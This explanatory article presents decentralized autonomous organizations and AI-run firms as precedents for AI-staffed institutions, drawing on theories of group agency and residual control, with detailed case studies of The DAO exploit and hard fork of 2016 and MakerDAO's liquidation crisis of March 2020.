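# Decentralized autonomous organizations and automated firms as precedents for AI-run institutions

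## What autonomous organizations, automated firms and group agents are

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is an organization that keeps its money and rules in computer programs on a blockchain, and whose members change those rules by voting. A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers so that none of them can alter an entry alone. An automated firm is a business in which software agents make most of the day-to-day decisions, such as what to stock and what to charge. DAOs first drew wide attention in 2016, and since 2025 people have also had AI agents run small firms. DAOs and automated firms are both attempts to run an institution with much less human management than a company or club usually needs, which makes them the closest precedents for institutions staffed by AI.

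The idea of a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is older than the working examples. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, a glossary entry in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, traces the modern term to the "decentralized autonomous corporation" of 2013, which an early promoter said was incorruptible and ran "without any human involvement". Vitalik Buterin's *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (2014) extended the idea from corporations to organizations in general. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs, in the same year. *Open Problems in DAOs* (Tan, Merk and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 2022 there were over 13,000 DAOs, with 1.6 million participants and 16 billion dollars between them.

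People still disagree about what each word in "decentralized autonomous organization" means. The glossary entry records disputes over whether "decentralized" describes only the underlying computers or also the people in charge, and whether "autonomous" means free of human intervention or only free of control by a small group. There is also no agreement on when a program's users count as an "organization".

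### How a DAO works

The basic component is the smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and runs exactly as written when someone sends it a message. In Buterin's example, a client who wants to pay $500 for a website locks the money in the contract. When the builder reports that the site is finished and the client agrees, the program releases the money. If the client does not agree, a judge decides after a seven-day wait. The program cannot assess the quality of a website, so even this small contract needs a person to settle disputes.

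A DAO typically uses one smart contract as its treasury and another to count votes. Members vote with governance tokens, which people can buy and sell. One token usually carries one vote, so influence depends on how many tokens a person holds, as it does with shares in a company. Token holders who do not want to study every question can assign their votes to a delegate, who may be a person or a firm.

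Suppose a DAO maintains a free accounting program. It has issued ten million tokens, and its treasury holds four million dollars in stablecoins, which are tokens meant to stay at a price of one dollar. One member wants the DAO to pay a security firm 60,000 dollars to check its code.

She starts on the DAO's web forum, where people argue about the price and the choice of firm, but nothing said there is binding. To make the proposal formal, she submits it to the voting contract. In this DAO, the contract accepts proposals only from accounts with at least 100,000 votes, so she must hold that many or find a delegate who does. Her submission contains a description in English and an instruction for the treasury, here "send 60,000 to this address". Only the instruction has any effect, so if the description promises a refund for bad work but the instruction contains no such condition, there will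 be no refund.

A day later the contract records how many votes each account has, and voting opens for five days. Tokens bought after that moment do not count for this proposal. At the close there are 520,000 votes in favour and 130,000 against. The contract then checks that there are more votes for than against, and that the votes in favour meet the quorum, the minimum level of participation, which this DAO has set at 4 percent of all tokens, or 400,000. The proposal passes, although holders voted only 6.5 percent of the tokens, and one more holder with 400,000 tokens could have defeated it by voting against it.

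The proposal then enters a timelock, a compulsory delay between approval and execution, in this case two days. During the delay, members can reread the instruction, and those who object can sell their tokens or, in a DAO that holds members' deposits, withdraw their money. Somebody then has to send a message to trigger execution, because a smart contract does not start itself. The program checks that the vote succeeded and that two days have passed. It then sends the 60,000 dollars without a treasurer's signature, and no bank can recall the payment.

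Thresholds and delays differ between DAOs, and some have no timelock. The procedure takes eight days in the example, but an attacker who finds a fault in the code may empty a treasury in minutes, so many DAOs also keep a way to bypass it. This is usually an admin key, which lets its holder pause, change or replace a smart contract without a members' vote. The key may be held by one person or by a multisignature wallet (multisig), an account that can be used only when a set number of named key holders sign, for example 9 of 12. Some DAOs also have an emergency council, a small body that may act at once without asking the members, usually through a multisig.

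Two more dependencies lie outside the DAO's own code. Many smart contracts need facts about the world, such as the price of a currency, and get them from outside data suppliers called oracles. Buterin noted that such suppliers could collude, feeding a program false data until it paid out everything it had for computing power that nobody had provided. The people who run the underlying blockchain's computers can also change its rules. A hard fork is a change to those rules that splits the chain in two if some participants refuse it.

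### Buterin's classification

Buterin sorted organizations by whether humans or automation occupy the centre, roughly where the direction comes from, and the edges, where particular tasks get done. He described a DAO as "automation at the center, humans at the edges". Ordinary organizations have humans in both places, robots have humans at the centre and automation at the edges, and a full artificial intelligence has automation in both.

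| | People at the edges | Automation at the edges |
|---|---|---|
| **People at the centre** | Ordinary organizations | Robots under human direction, as in a car maker with welding machines |
| **Automation at the centre** | DAOs; a shop with an AI manager and human staff | A fully autonomous AI |

The car maker stays a conventional firm however many machines it buys, because its directors still choose the models and set the budget. The shop belongs in the same cell as the DAO because software decides its stock and opening hours, while people carry the boxes.

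Buterin also required a DAO to have internal capital, meaning something valuable that it owns and can use to reward people for doing things. By this definition, the file-sharing system BitTorrent is only a decentralized application because it owns nothing.

By Buterin's own test, however, many present-day DAOs would not qualify as DAOs. He distinguished a DAO from a decentralized organization, in which people make the decisions and code only sets the procedure and enforces the result. The test is whether participants treat collusion as a fault, as they do in a DAO, or as an intended way to steer the organization. The vote on the security firm is clearly an example of a decentralized organization. Later usage dropped the distinction, and token voting became standard. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026) reports that Buterin himself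 now finds this design inefficient and vulnerable to capture.

Buterin also admitted that the line is hard to draw, and gave Bitcoin as an example. He counted it as a DAO because it normally runs on the uncoordinated self-interest of its participants. But in 2013, someone produced a block of transactions that version 0.8 of the main Bitcoin software accepted and version 0.7 rejected, which split the ledger. Most mining pools, the groups whose computers add new blocks, had moved to 0.8, while most users were still on 0.7. The pool operators agreed in an online chat to switch to the chain that the older software accepted, and within six hours it had overtaken the other. This was technically a majority attack on the network, but the community accepted it as legitimate. Buterin concluded that Bitcoin is a DAO with an imperfection in its autonomy.

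### Automated firms

An automated firm is built around an AI agent and does not need a blockchain. The agent is a language model with tools, memory and a goal, and it acts over many steps. Its tools might be an email account, a payment card and a supplier's order page. A person or a company owns the business and gives the agent instructions in ordinary language.

Such a firm relies on a model's judgement where a DAO relies on fixed code. Suppose a supplier delivers 80 of the 100 boxes ordered but bills for all 100. A smart contract pays or withholds payment according to conditions its programmers wrote in advance, and it follows those conditions even if the programmers never considered short deliveries. An AI manager can compare the invoice with the order. It may then pay for 80 boxes, write to complain, or pay in full because the supplier's email was persuasive. Anyone with the skill can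 inspect a smart contract before trusting it with money, and it will apply the same conditions to every invoice. A model offers no such assurance, but it can handle cases that nobody wrote rules for.

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) draws a similar distinction between a pre-programmed factory robot in a closed setting, which may be best seen as an advanced tool, and a system that makes high-stakes decisions in an environment nobody fully controls, which is a decision-maker. Buterin saw the difference as one of degree. He imagined a cloud-computing business that runs itself and uses its profits to rent more servers. The simplest version can rent only from a fixed list of suppliers. A better one works out how to rent from any supplier whose website it can find, and a much better one discovers new industries and enters them. DAO code like the code that paid the security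 firm is near the bottom of that scale, and an AI shop manager is a good deal higher.

DAOs and automated firms also differ in how quickly the people in charge can change them. A DAO's members have to vote to change its rules, and often wait before the change takes effect, whereas the owner of an automated firm can rewrite the agent's instructions in a minute or switch the agent off.

### What makes a group an agent

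None of this settles whether a DAO or an automated firm is an agent, something with aims of its own, or only a device through which people pursue theirs. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit set out conditions for agency in a book of 2011. In List's later wording, an agent is an entity that has:

- representational states, which encode how things are (its "beliefs");
- motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be (its "desires" or "goals");
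- a capacity to act on its environment in pursuit of the goals and in line with the beliefs.

Even a simple machine can be an agent. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) describes a robot whose one goal is to set objects upright on a table. When its sensors find a bottle or a cup lying on its side, the robot rolls up to it, grips it and stands it up, adjusting for size, shape and distance. It may misjudge a bottle's position in bad light or knock a glass off the edge, but it is still an agent because in normal conditions it reliably forms representations and acts on them. A sunflower that turns with the sun is not an agent, because it can cope with hardly any variation.

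A group agent is a group that has beliefs and goals of its own and acts on them fairly consistently. List argues that economists and political scientists cannot explain the behaviour of firms and states without treating them as agents, and that we may provisionally take a property to be real if we need it in our best explanations. This is his reply to the objection that "Microsoft intends to raise profits" is only shorthand for what its managers intend. The argument depends on how good those explanations are, so it supports agency for firms but not for groups whose behaviour could be explained just as well by describing their individual members.

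Acting together is also not enough to make a group an agent. In Pettit's example, a crowd on a beach forms a human chain to save a drowning child. They share a goal and achieve it, but there is no fact about what the group would have done if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. A corporation or a church has procedures for working out new plans in new circumstances, and those procedures outlast changes of personnel. Pettit calls this purposive flexibility.

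Human groups also need their members' acquiescence. Unlike ants, which serve a colony almost by reflex, people go along with an organization knowingly, even if they do so unwillingly or because they have no other job. They have to accept a voice that settles what the group believes and wants. A single spokesperson can supply that voice, as Thomas Hobbes proposed in the seventeenth century. Pettit warns that the result may then be one powerful individual whom others serve rather than a group agent.

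Majority voting, the seemingly obvious alternative, has a defect that Pettit demonstrates with three voters and three linked questions. Let p be "the treasury can afford an audit" and q be "the auditor is competent".

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | yes | yes |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each voter is consistent, but the majority affirms p, affirms q and denies that both hold. No agent could act on all three judgements at once. Other procedures that build the group's view question by question from the members' views have much the same problem. Pettit's remedy is a straw vote. The members vote, check the result against what they have already decided and, if the two conflict, discuss which judgement to give up. The group can then hold a view that most of its members rejected on that question, and in this sense it has a mind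 of its own.

A group with such a voice can also commit itself. Its authorized statement creates its intention, so if it fails to act on the statement, it cannot claim, as a person can, to have misread its own mind. Creditors and customers can therefore hold it to what it said.

### Residual control

Pettit allows that whoever speaks for a group may leave ordinary business to routine and step in only when problems arise. Economists have studied this reserve power as a question about contracts. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Oliver Hart (2017) recalls how he and Sanford Grossman arrived at the question in the summer of 1983. Earlier theory had assumed that contracts cover everything that can ever happen. Real contracts leave important things out, so the question that matters is "who has the right to decide about the missing things?" Grossman and Hart called this right residual control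 and identified it with ownership, meaning that the owner of an asset decides on every use of it that no contract has specified.

Hart illustrates the point with a power plant built next to a coal mine. Their owners sign a long-term contract for coal, but it cannot list every possible impurity. Ten years later, the mine's owner starts to deliver coal with a high ash content, which is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn. The contract does not forbid this and there is no other mine nearby, so the plant's owner must pay whatever the mine's owner asks for cleaner coal. If the plant's owner had bought the mine at the start, it could have ordered the mine's manager to supply cleaner coal. But if the manager is the only person able to run the mine, she can demand a huge raise for changing the coal, whoever owns the mine.

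Control can also shift with circumstances. Hart cites research by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg on venture capital contracts, in which an investor may gain control of the board if a start-up's earnings fall below a stated level. A DAO's emergency council is a similar device, but an emergency is often harder to verify than an earnings figure.

Hart's theory concerns assets that courts will protect for their owner, and it needs some adjustment for code. People argue over a gap in a paper contract, but a smart contract with a gap usually keeps running and may do something nobody wanted. Residual control over a DAO is therefore the power to halt, change or reverse what the code does. Token holders may have this power if eight days is soon enough. Otherwise it may lie with the holders of an admin key, the people who run the blockchain, or a few developers who, like the manager of the mine, are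 the only ones who understand the program. In an automated firm, residual control formally belongs to the owner, who may not be watching when the agent meets a case outside its instructions.

Published rules are a poor guide to who controls such an organization. A better test is to find an event that the rules did not foresee, and to ask who decided what happened next and whether anyone could have refused. When Bitcoin split in 2013, a few pool operators in a chat room decided what to do, although they had no such role under the software's rules.

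## The DAO of 2016: a code exploit and the decision to reverse it

The first large DAO, which its founders named The DAO, launched in 2016 and within weeks faced an event that its rules did not cover. It was an investment fund with no managers. People bought tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, and were to vote on which projects to fund, hoping to share the profits. According to CoinDesk's *The DAO Crisis*, Christoph Jentzsch, who had co-founded a company called Slock.it in Germany, began writing the code in the summer of 2015, intending it as a crowdfunding program.

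The DAO had raised about 12 million ether (some accounts say 12.7 million), worth roughly 150 million dollars, when its sale closed at the end of May 2016. Crypto Valley Journal's *TheDAO relaunches as Ethereum Security Fund with 220 million dollars* reports that over 11,000 investors put in about 14 percent of all ether then in existence. Because The DAO held so much of the currency, a fault in its code was bound to become a problem for Ethereum as a whole.

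### What the members agreed to

The sale website explained the fund in ordinary English, but it also stated that the smart contract's code set the terms and prevailed over any description that differed from it.

The code reserved one job for named people, called curators. The DAO could pay a contractor only if the curators had put the contractor's address on an approved list, though they could not spend the fund's money themselves. Slock.it chose them from well-known Ethereum developers, including Buterin, and they acted through a multisig. They were supposed to check that a proposal came from the people it claimed to come from and that its code matched its description.

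Members who disliked the fund's direction could leave through a process called a split. A member proposed the split, waited a week, and then moved her share of the ether into a "child DAO", a new copy of the same contract with a curator she chose. Nobody could take money out of the child DAO for its first 27 days.

Two days before the token sale closed, Mark, Zamfir and Sirer (2016) warned in *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on "The DAO"* that The DAO's voting rules encouraged members to vote strategically rather than honestly. Voting tied up a member's tokens until the poll closed, so someone who thought a proposal was bad might do better to leave without voting. Zamfir was one of The DAO's curators. The fault later used to drain the fund was in the code for splitting from it, not in the voting rules.

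### The flaw

The contract carried out a split in the wrong order. It sent the member's ether to the child DAO, then paid her any reward the fund owed her, and only after that set her balance to zero. On Ethereum, a payment to an account that is a program can run that program. An attacker could write a program that responded to the reward payment by calling the split function again, while the ledger still showed the full balance.

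Suppose the fund holds 1,000 ether, of which 100 belong to the attacker, and the attacker's program repeats the claim twice.

| Step | Attacker's recorded balance | Ether left in the fund | Ether in the attacker's child DAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| First claim | 100 | 900 | 100 |
| Second claim, made during the first | 100 | 800 | 200 |
| Third claim, made during the second | 100 | 700 | 300 |
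| The contract finally clears the balance | 0 | 700 | 300 |

The other members still have claims to 900 ether, but the fund has only 700. If the contract had cleared the balance before paying, the second claim would have paid out nothing.

The attacker filed a split proposal, number 59, titled "Lonely, so Lonely", and waited the required week. A limit on nested calls meant the attacker's program could repeat the withdrawal only about thirty times in a row. To get around this, the program moved its tokens to a second account just before the contract cleared the first, so the contract cleared an empty account. The program then moved the tokens back and started again.

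Programmers already knew about this kind of bug, and Slock.it had prepared an update that fixed the order of payment in the rewards function. But the split function called the rewards function, and the two together would have remained open to attack even with the update. Reviewers had tended to check functions one at a time, so they missed a fault that appeared only when the two were combined.

About 3.6 million ether, worth between $50 million and $70 million, left the fund on 17 June 2016. The price of ether fell from $20 to $15 on the news.

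### Five weeks of improvisation

The child DAO's waiting period was the one rule that helped, though nobody had designed it as a defence against theft. On the day of the attack, Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, told users that the attacker could not withdraw anything for about 27 days. Even then the attacker could only start the process, because a payment out of the child DAO needed its own vote. But The DAO's members could not use the delay to vote their money back, because their votes had no power over a child DAO. Any recovery of the ether would have to come from outside the fund's rules.

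Volunteers calling themselves the Robin Hood group acted first. The fault was still there, so anyone who copied the attack could take the rest of the fund. A new split would have taken a week, so the group looked for existing split proposals that were about to come due. On 21 June they used the attacker's method to move most of the remaining ether into a child DAO they controlled. ForkLog (2016) reported that Alex Van de Sande, a curator who worked for the Ethereum Foundation, announced it on Twitter: "DAO IS BEING SECURELY DRAINED. DO NOT PANIC." By then the group held about $89 million worth of ether and had left about $4 million worth behind.

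No vote had authorized them, and they could still lose the money because child DAOs ran the same faulty code as the parent. The attacker had voted for later splits to gain a stake in the resulting child DAOs and attack them too.

Buterin's notice had also proposed a soft fork, a tightening of the rules that takes effect if enough miners adopt it. Miners, whose computers add new blocks, would refuse any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its children. This would have trapped the stolen ether for good, and members could have shared what the volunteers had saved, about 0.70 ether for each ether invested. Most miners seemed willing, and the change was due to start on 30 June.

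Two days before that date, Hacking Distributed (2016), a blog by the computer scientist Emin Gün Sirer and colleagues, explained how the soft fork would expose Ethereum to a new attack. Everyone who runs a program on Ethereum pays the miner a fee, called gas, for the computation, which makes it expensive to flood the network with useless work. Under the soft fork, a miner might run a long calculation, find that its last step touched The DAO, and have to discard it without collecting the fee. An attacker could therefore send such calculations for free, and could promise a very high fee to make miners run them first. Miners could not reliably spot them in advance, because in general the only way to find out what a program does is to run it. The developers dropped the soft fork.

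The remaining options were a hard fork or doing nothing. Hacking Distributed estimated that without any fork, investors would lose between 30 and 100 percent of their money, depending on how the contest between the attacker and the volunteers turned out.

In mid-July, supporters and opponents of a hard fork voted on a website called Carbonvote. To vote, an ether holder sent an empty transaction from her account to a "yes" or a "no" address, and the site counted all the ether in the account. People with no money in The DAO could also vote. Holders of about 87 percent of the ether counted voted for the fork, but all the voters together held less than 6 percent of all ether.

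The poll was not binding. In *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd had argued that a coin vote should be built into Ethereum's rules. He expected that if the vote was only informative and the result was unclear on the day, people would look to figureheads like Buterin to decide. The poll's result was lopsided enough to avoid that, but someone still had to choose to act on it. The developers of Geth, the most widely used Ethereum software, did so by making the fork the default, which operators could switch off.

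The hard fork took effect on 20 July 2016. The new software reassigned roughly 12 million ether from The DAO and its child DAOs to a refund contract without rewinding the blockchain. The contract paid 1 ether for every 100 tokens. About a tenth of the community refused the change and kept the original chain going as Ethereum Classic, and exchanges began to list its currency four days later. Everyone who had held ether before the fork now held coins on both chains, and the attacker kept the proceeds on Ethereum Classic.

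So the decision lay with the few developers who wrote the new software, and with the miners, exchanges and users who accepted it. Any of them could refuse, and some did. Most members of The DAO got their money back, but the fund was gone. Ethereum could no longer claim that no one could interfere with a contract once it was running.

### Was the code the agreement?

The day after the attack, someone claiming to be the attacker published an anonymous open letter. In the passage that Fortune (2016) printed, the writer described finding a "feature where splitting is rewarded with additional ether" and said they had "rightfully claimed 3,641,694 ether". The letter may have been a hoax, but its argument does not depend on who wrote it. Buyers had accepted that the code overrode every description of it, and the code paid repeated claims. On those terms, the withdrawal was allowed, and the fork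 took ether that belonged to the attacker.

The reply is that everyone knew the members had paid into the fund to invest in projects, not to compete for its money. The code supports this reading. The split function ends by cancelling the member's tokens, and a programmer's comment there reads "Burn DAO Tokens". Cancelling them would be pointless if a member was entitled to claim her share as often as she liked. The programmers had made a mistake in carrying out an obvious intention, and courts sometimes correct such mistakes in paper contracts.

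This argument is persuasive about what the programmers meant, but it is awkward for anyone who had used The DAO's terms to promote it. Under those terms, buyers were not supposed to rely on anyone's account of the fund's purpose. If purpose can override code, someone has to say what the purpose was, and the fund had been advertised as not needing such a person.

Bruce Fenton, an investor in The DAO, also argued publicly against the fork, even though he told Motherboard that the attacker had behaved unethically and that the programmers of "a bad contract" were next in line for the blame. The worry was how a rescue would affect every other contract. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) asked how smart contracts were any better than paper ones if people could reverse them, though it found watching a thief drain the fund hardly more attractive.

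IOG, a blockchain company led by a former Ethereum co-founder, also opposed the fork and thought the real failure was in governance. Several founders had started businesses with obligations to their own investors. The Ethereum Foundation should have been the neutral body, but IOG doubted that its leaders had stayed neutral. This doubt had some basis, since Buterin and Van de Sande were both curators of the fund that needed rescuing.

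The letter's argument still has a gap. The DAO's terms governed its members' dealings with the fund, but the people who ran Ethereum's computers had never promised to execute the contract forever and were free to run different software. This answers the attacker's complaint, but it also means the defenders of the fork have to admit that a smart contract runs exactly as written only as long as those people let it. Buterin came close to admitting this in his notice of 17 June, when he advised programmers not to put more than about 10 million dollars into a contract but made an exception for systems that the community could easily "hard fork" if a bug turned up.

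### How much control the token holders had

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments, considered who controlled The DAO in order to determine whether its tokens were securities, like shares, which a seller normally has to register. Under American law, that depends partly on whether investors expect to profit from other people's efforts. If the token holders had really run the fund, they would have been more like business partners than investors.

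In July 2017, the SEC (2017) found that token holders had not run The DAO. They could vote only on proposals the curators had already approved, and they often had too little information to judge those, so the SEC considered their votes largely perfunctory. Holders also had difficulty joining together to force a change because they were numerous, scattered and mostly known to each other only by pseudonyms. The SEC concluded that they depended in practice on Slock.it, its founders and the curators, and that the tokens were therefore securities. It brought no charges, so no court tested the finding, and The DAO had never funded a project, which might have shown how its voters made decisions. But the events of June and July 2016 fit the SEC's description well.

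### The leftover ether

The refund contract paid the original price of 1 ether per 100 tokens, but late buyers had paid more, and the surplus had gone into a separate account. Many of these buyers never collected their surplus. By January 2026 the recovery contracts held 70,500 ether and a multisig belonging to the curators held another 4,600, including ether that people had sent to the wrong address. Griff Green, one of the 2016 volunteers, told Unchained (2026), "We never touched any of those funds."

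The curators had decided in 2016 that unclaimed money should go towards Ethereum's security, and in January 2026 Green and others announced a fund to do it. Seven curators, again including Buterin, oversee the fund. According to Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* (2026), the plan was to stake about 69,420 ether, which means locking it up with the network to earn interest, and to give away the interest, about 8 million dollars a year. A separate pool remains for refunds, and Unchained reported that people were still contacting Green with claims.

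The first grant round opened in April 2026 with 500 ether, according to EtherWorld's *TheDAO Security Fund Deploys Its First $1M* (2026). It used quadratic funding, which adds more to a project with many small donors than to one with a single large donor. By November the whole endowment had fallen from over $220 million to $116 million, according to Harrison's *Security Alliance's latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave* (2026).

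The Security Alliance, one of the applicants in a second round, is a permanent version of the improvised Robin Hood group. It runs an emergency line for projects under attack, and projects can authorize its volunteers in advance to step in. Some later DAOs have written emergency powers into their own rules, as Arbitrum did with its elected council. The Robin Hood volunteers had no such permission in June 2016, and The DAO had no procedure for its members to grant it in time.

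## MakerDAO: an automated lender in the crash of March 2020 and after

MakerDAO, an Ethereum-based lender founded by Rune Christensen, had a working procedure for changing its rules within days, unlike The DAO. It needed that procedure in March 2020, when the price of ether fell by more than 40 percent in a day and MakerDAO's automatic auctions gave away about $8 million of its borrowers' ether.

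MakerDAO issues a dollar stablecoin called Dai. A borrower locks ether or another approved asset in a smart contract called a Vault, and the contract creates new Dai for her. She gets the ether back when she repays the Dai plus a yearly stability fee. Nobody checks her credit or knows her name, so the collateral has to be worth more than the loan. For ether, the minimum was 150 percent of the loan. Holders of a governance token, MKR, vote on the fees, the collateral minimums and the list of approved assets, and they bear the loss if the collateral fails to cover the Dai.

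### From a price feed to an auction

The contracts get the price of ether from oracles that MKR holders have approved. As Kjaeer (2021) explains in *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system*, the system takes the median of the reported prices, so an attacker would have to control half of the oracles to set the price. A second contract delays each new price by an hour, which gives borrowers time to repay or add collateral. Once the price takes effect, anyone can trigger the liquidation of a Vault whose collateral has fallen below the minimum. The system seizes the ether, adds a 13 percent penalty to the debt and auctions the ether for Dai. Most bidders are programs called keepers, which outsiders run for profit.

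Suppose a borrower locks up 50 ether at $194 each, worth $9,700, and borrows 5,000 Dai. Ignoring the stability fee, her collateral must stay above $7,500, so she is safe as long as ether stays above $150. The price then drops to $130 before she can react. Her ether is now worth $6,500, and with the penalty she owes 5,650 Dai.

In the auction, keepers first raise their bids for all 50 ether until someone offers the full 5,650 Dai, then compete by accepting less ether for the same payment. If the last bidder settles for 44 ether, he makes a small profit and the borrower gets the other 6 back. But if someone bids zero and nobody outbids him before time runs out, he gets all 50.

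| | Auction with competing bidders | Auction won for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Winner pays | 5,650 Dai | 0 Dai |
| Winner receives | 44 ether ($5,720) | 50 ether ($6,500) |
| Borrower gets back | 6 ether ($780) | nothing |
| Dai left without collateral | none | 5,000 |

In both cases the borrower keeps the 5,000 Dai she borrowed. If the bid is zero, she loses 6 ether, and most of the loss falls on the system, which now has 5,000 Dai in circulation with no collateral backing them.

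In that case, the rules required MakerDAO to first use its surplus, the Dai it had saved from fees. If the surplus ran out, the system would create new MKR and sell it for Dai in a debt auction. The new MKR would reduce every existing holder's share, and that risk was supposed to make holders careful about the loans they approved.

### 12 and 13 March 2020

On 12 March, during the panic over COVID-19, ether fell from $194 to $111, according to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?*. So many people rushed to sell ether or rescue their loans that Ethereum could not process all the transactions. Users offered higher fees to get theirs through first, and the day's average fee rose more than sixfold.

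The oracles' updates got stuck in the same queue. At one point MakerDAO's contracts were using a price of $166 when the market price was about $130. Some borrowers used the delay to save their Vaults. Others had paid for services that add collateral automatically when the price drops to a chosen level. But the reported price fell more than 20 percent in one update, passing that level before the services could act.

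Liquidations started quickly. Kjaeer found that on those two days the median Vault lost its ether only 2.6 minutes after falling below the minimum. The system failed when it tried to sell the ether it had seized. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) counts 4,447 auctions from around 1,200 Vaults, with only about four keepers to bid in them. One belonged to the Maker Foundation, the non-profit that maintained the software, and technical problems kept it from bidding for several hours. Another ran out of Dai. The other two placed bids of almost nothing.

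Dai was hard to get because borrowers were buying it to repay their loans. Its price reached $1.126. *While Stability Lasts* (2020), a mathematical study of stablecoins, compares the episode to a short squeeze, in which people who have to buy back an asset drive up its price for one another. A keeper's Dai also stayed locked in an auction until someone outbid him or the auction ended. If he won, he then had to sell the ether for more Dai on exchanges that were also congested.

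Bidders had ten minutes to answer a bid, which was too short when an ordinary transaction might not get through. Almost 800 auctions ended between three and four in the afternoon, and Kjaeer found that at least three quarters of them brought in practically nothing. Prices recovered in the evening, then collapsed again after midnight. Of the 4,094 ether auctions on the two days, 29.6 percent covered the debt, compared with 96.8 percent before the crash. ForkLog cites a count by the research company Whiterabbit of 1,462 auctions won with bids of zero, for ether worth $8.325 million.

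Some people suspected that the congestion was partly deliberate. Kjaeer describes an analysis according to which someone flooded the queue with transactions whose fees were too low to go through, and replaced some of them more than twenty times a minute. This would have overloaded some of Ethereum's computers and misled the programs that keepers used to estimate fees. Many keepers also never checked whether a bid had gone through. Ethereum processes an account's transactions in order, so one stuck bid could block all of that keeper's later bids. Kjaeer did not test the claim of deliberate flooding, and MakerDAO said there was too little evidence to confirm or rule out an attack.

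Either way, bidders won ether for nothing without breaking the code. MakerDAO's *Governance Polls* (2021), which preserves the announcement of the first emergency vote, states that there had been "no hack, no bug". Unlike The DAO's split function, MakerDAO's auctions worked as their programmers intended, but the design relied on at least two solvent bidders competing for every lot. On days outside the crash, the median auction fetched 97.4 percent of the market price, so keepers earned little, and Kjaeer suggests that this may have discouraged others from competing with them.

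### Two weeks of votes

The Foundation held daily calls to discuss countermeasures, according to DELab, a research centre at the University of Warsaw. The most drastic option, an emergency shutdown, would have closed the whole system, but the participants preferred to repair it while it ran.

On 13 March, MKR holders voted to extend the window for answering a bid from ten minutes to six hours, although this locked up keepers' Dai for longer. They also raised the maximum lot from 50 ether to 500 so that keepers would need fewer transactions.

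MakerDAO's *Executive Vote* (2020) of 15 March cut the stability fee from 4 percent to 0.5 percent to encourage people to create more Dai. It also activated a module for freezing liquidations and shortened the timelock on future votes from 24 hours to 4. The shorter timelock let holders correct the next problem faster but left everyone else less time to notice a bad decision.

Two days later, holders approved USDC, a stablecoin whose issuer keeps dollars in reserve, as collateral. Owners of USDC could now lock it up to create Dai, which keepers needed for the auctions. MakerDAO's *USDC Approved by Maker Governance as the Third Collateral Type* (2020) records that holders debated how a centrally issued asset would affect the project and whether to vote outside the usual schedule. They set a minimum collateral ratio of 125 percent, fixed the price of USDC at one dollar and left liquidation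 switched off, so MakerDAO neither checked the market price of USDC nor sold the USDC of borrowers who fell below the minimum.

The shortfall of about 5.4 million Dai remained. Debt auctions were due to begin two days after the first liquidations, but MKR holders voted to postpone them. *Episode 77*, the notes of a governance call, gives the new delay as 6.5 days. In each auction, bidders offered a fixed 50,000 Dai, and the winner was whoever would accept the fewest MKR in return. Bidding started at 250 MKR, or 200 Dai per MKR. Because the amount of Dai was fixed, no one could bid zero Dai.

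The Block's *MKR auctions conclude with crypto venture firm Paradigm* reports that the auctions sold 20,980 MKR for 5.3 million Dai between 19 and 28 March, or about 253 Dai per MKR. There were 36 bidders, but Paradigm won 72 of the 106 auctions. Addresses connected with the Foundation won the first 33, and the Foundation said it was helping outside bidders take part, not buying for itself. The Block traced most of that MKR to a new address that probably belonged to Paradigm. Paradigm's purchases nearly doubled the roughly 15,000 MKR it already held at another address.

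Even the automatic part of the rescue took some organizing. Holders had to vote to unblock the later debt auctions. *Episode 83* (2020), the notes of another governance call, records a worry that they would have less than a day to fetch the devices that store their keys and pass the vote. Somebody would have to campaign to get them to vote.

### The borrowers' claim

The debt auctions restored the backing of Dai but did not compensate borrowers who had lost all their ether. MKR holders voted in early April to refund them, and a working group spent months on a plan. MakerDAO's *Vault Compensation Plan Approval Poll* (2020) offered payments of up to 24.67 percent of a Vault's collateral, less any share the borrower had already recovered. That is the share a borrower at the minimum collateral ratio of 150 percent would have got back if the ether had sold at full value. With 5,000 Dai of debt,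 she would have had $7,500 of ether. After repaying the debt and a 650 Dai penalty, she would have had $1,850 left, or 24.67 percent of her collateral. At the plan's rate of one MKR for every 250 Dai, she would have received 7.4 MKR.

The poll closed on 22 September 2020, with 65 percent of the vote against compensating the borrowers. CoinDesk counted only 38 votes and found that large holders dominated the result. It put the borrowers' losses at 8.33 million dollars, but that is roughly the value of all the ether sold for nothing and doesn't subtract the Dai they had borrowed and kept. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) gives a better estimate, that borrowers got back up to 2.5 million dollars less than they would have if the auctions had worked.

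In the MKR holders' defence, the published rules promised borrowers an auction and any leftover ether, not a fair price, and the holders had already paid once to cover the missing Dai. But borrowers had reason to expect more than one bidder, and as borrowers they had no vote on the ten-minute window that contributed to their losses. Compensation would have been paid in new MKR, which, as CoinDesk (2020) pointed out, gave every voter a financial reason to refuse it.

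### Why it survived

MakerDAO's real capital buffer was its power to dilute MKR holders by issuing more of the token. Its savings before the crash were about $500,000, a small fraction of what the system needed, according to a post on its forum quoted by ForkLog. Dilution worked because investors were still willing to pay 5.3 million Dai for new MKR a week after the crash. They could reasonably expect the business to continue. *Making Maker* (2020) gives about 83 million Dai in circulation on 1 April, so the shortfall had been about 6.5 percent of the total, and most loans still had ample ether behind them. An algorithmic stablecoin such as Terra, which also relied on issuing a second token, had no comparable collateral.

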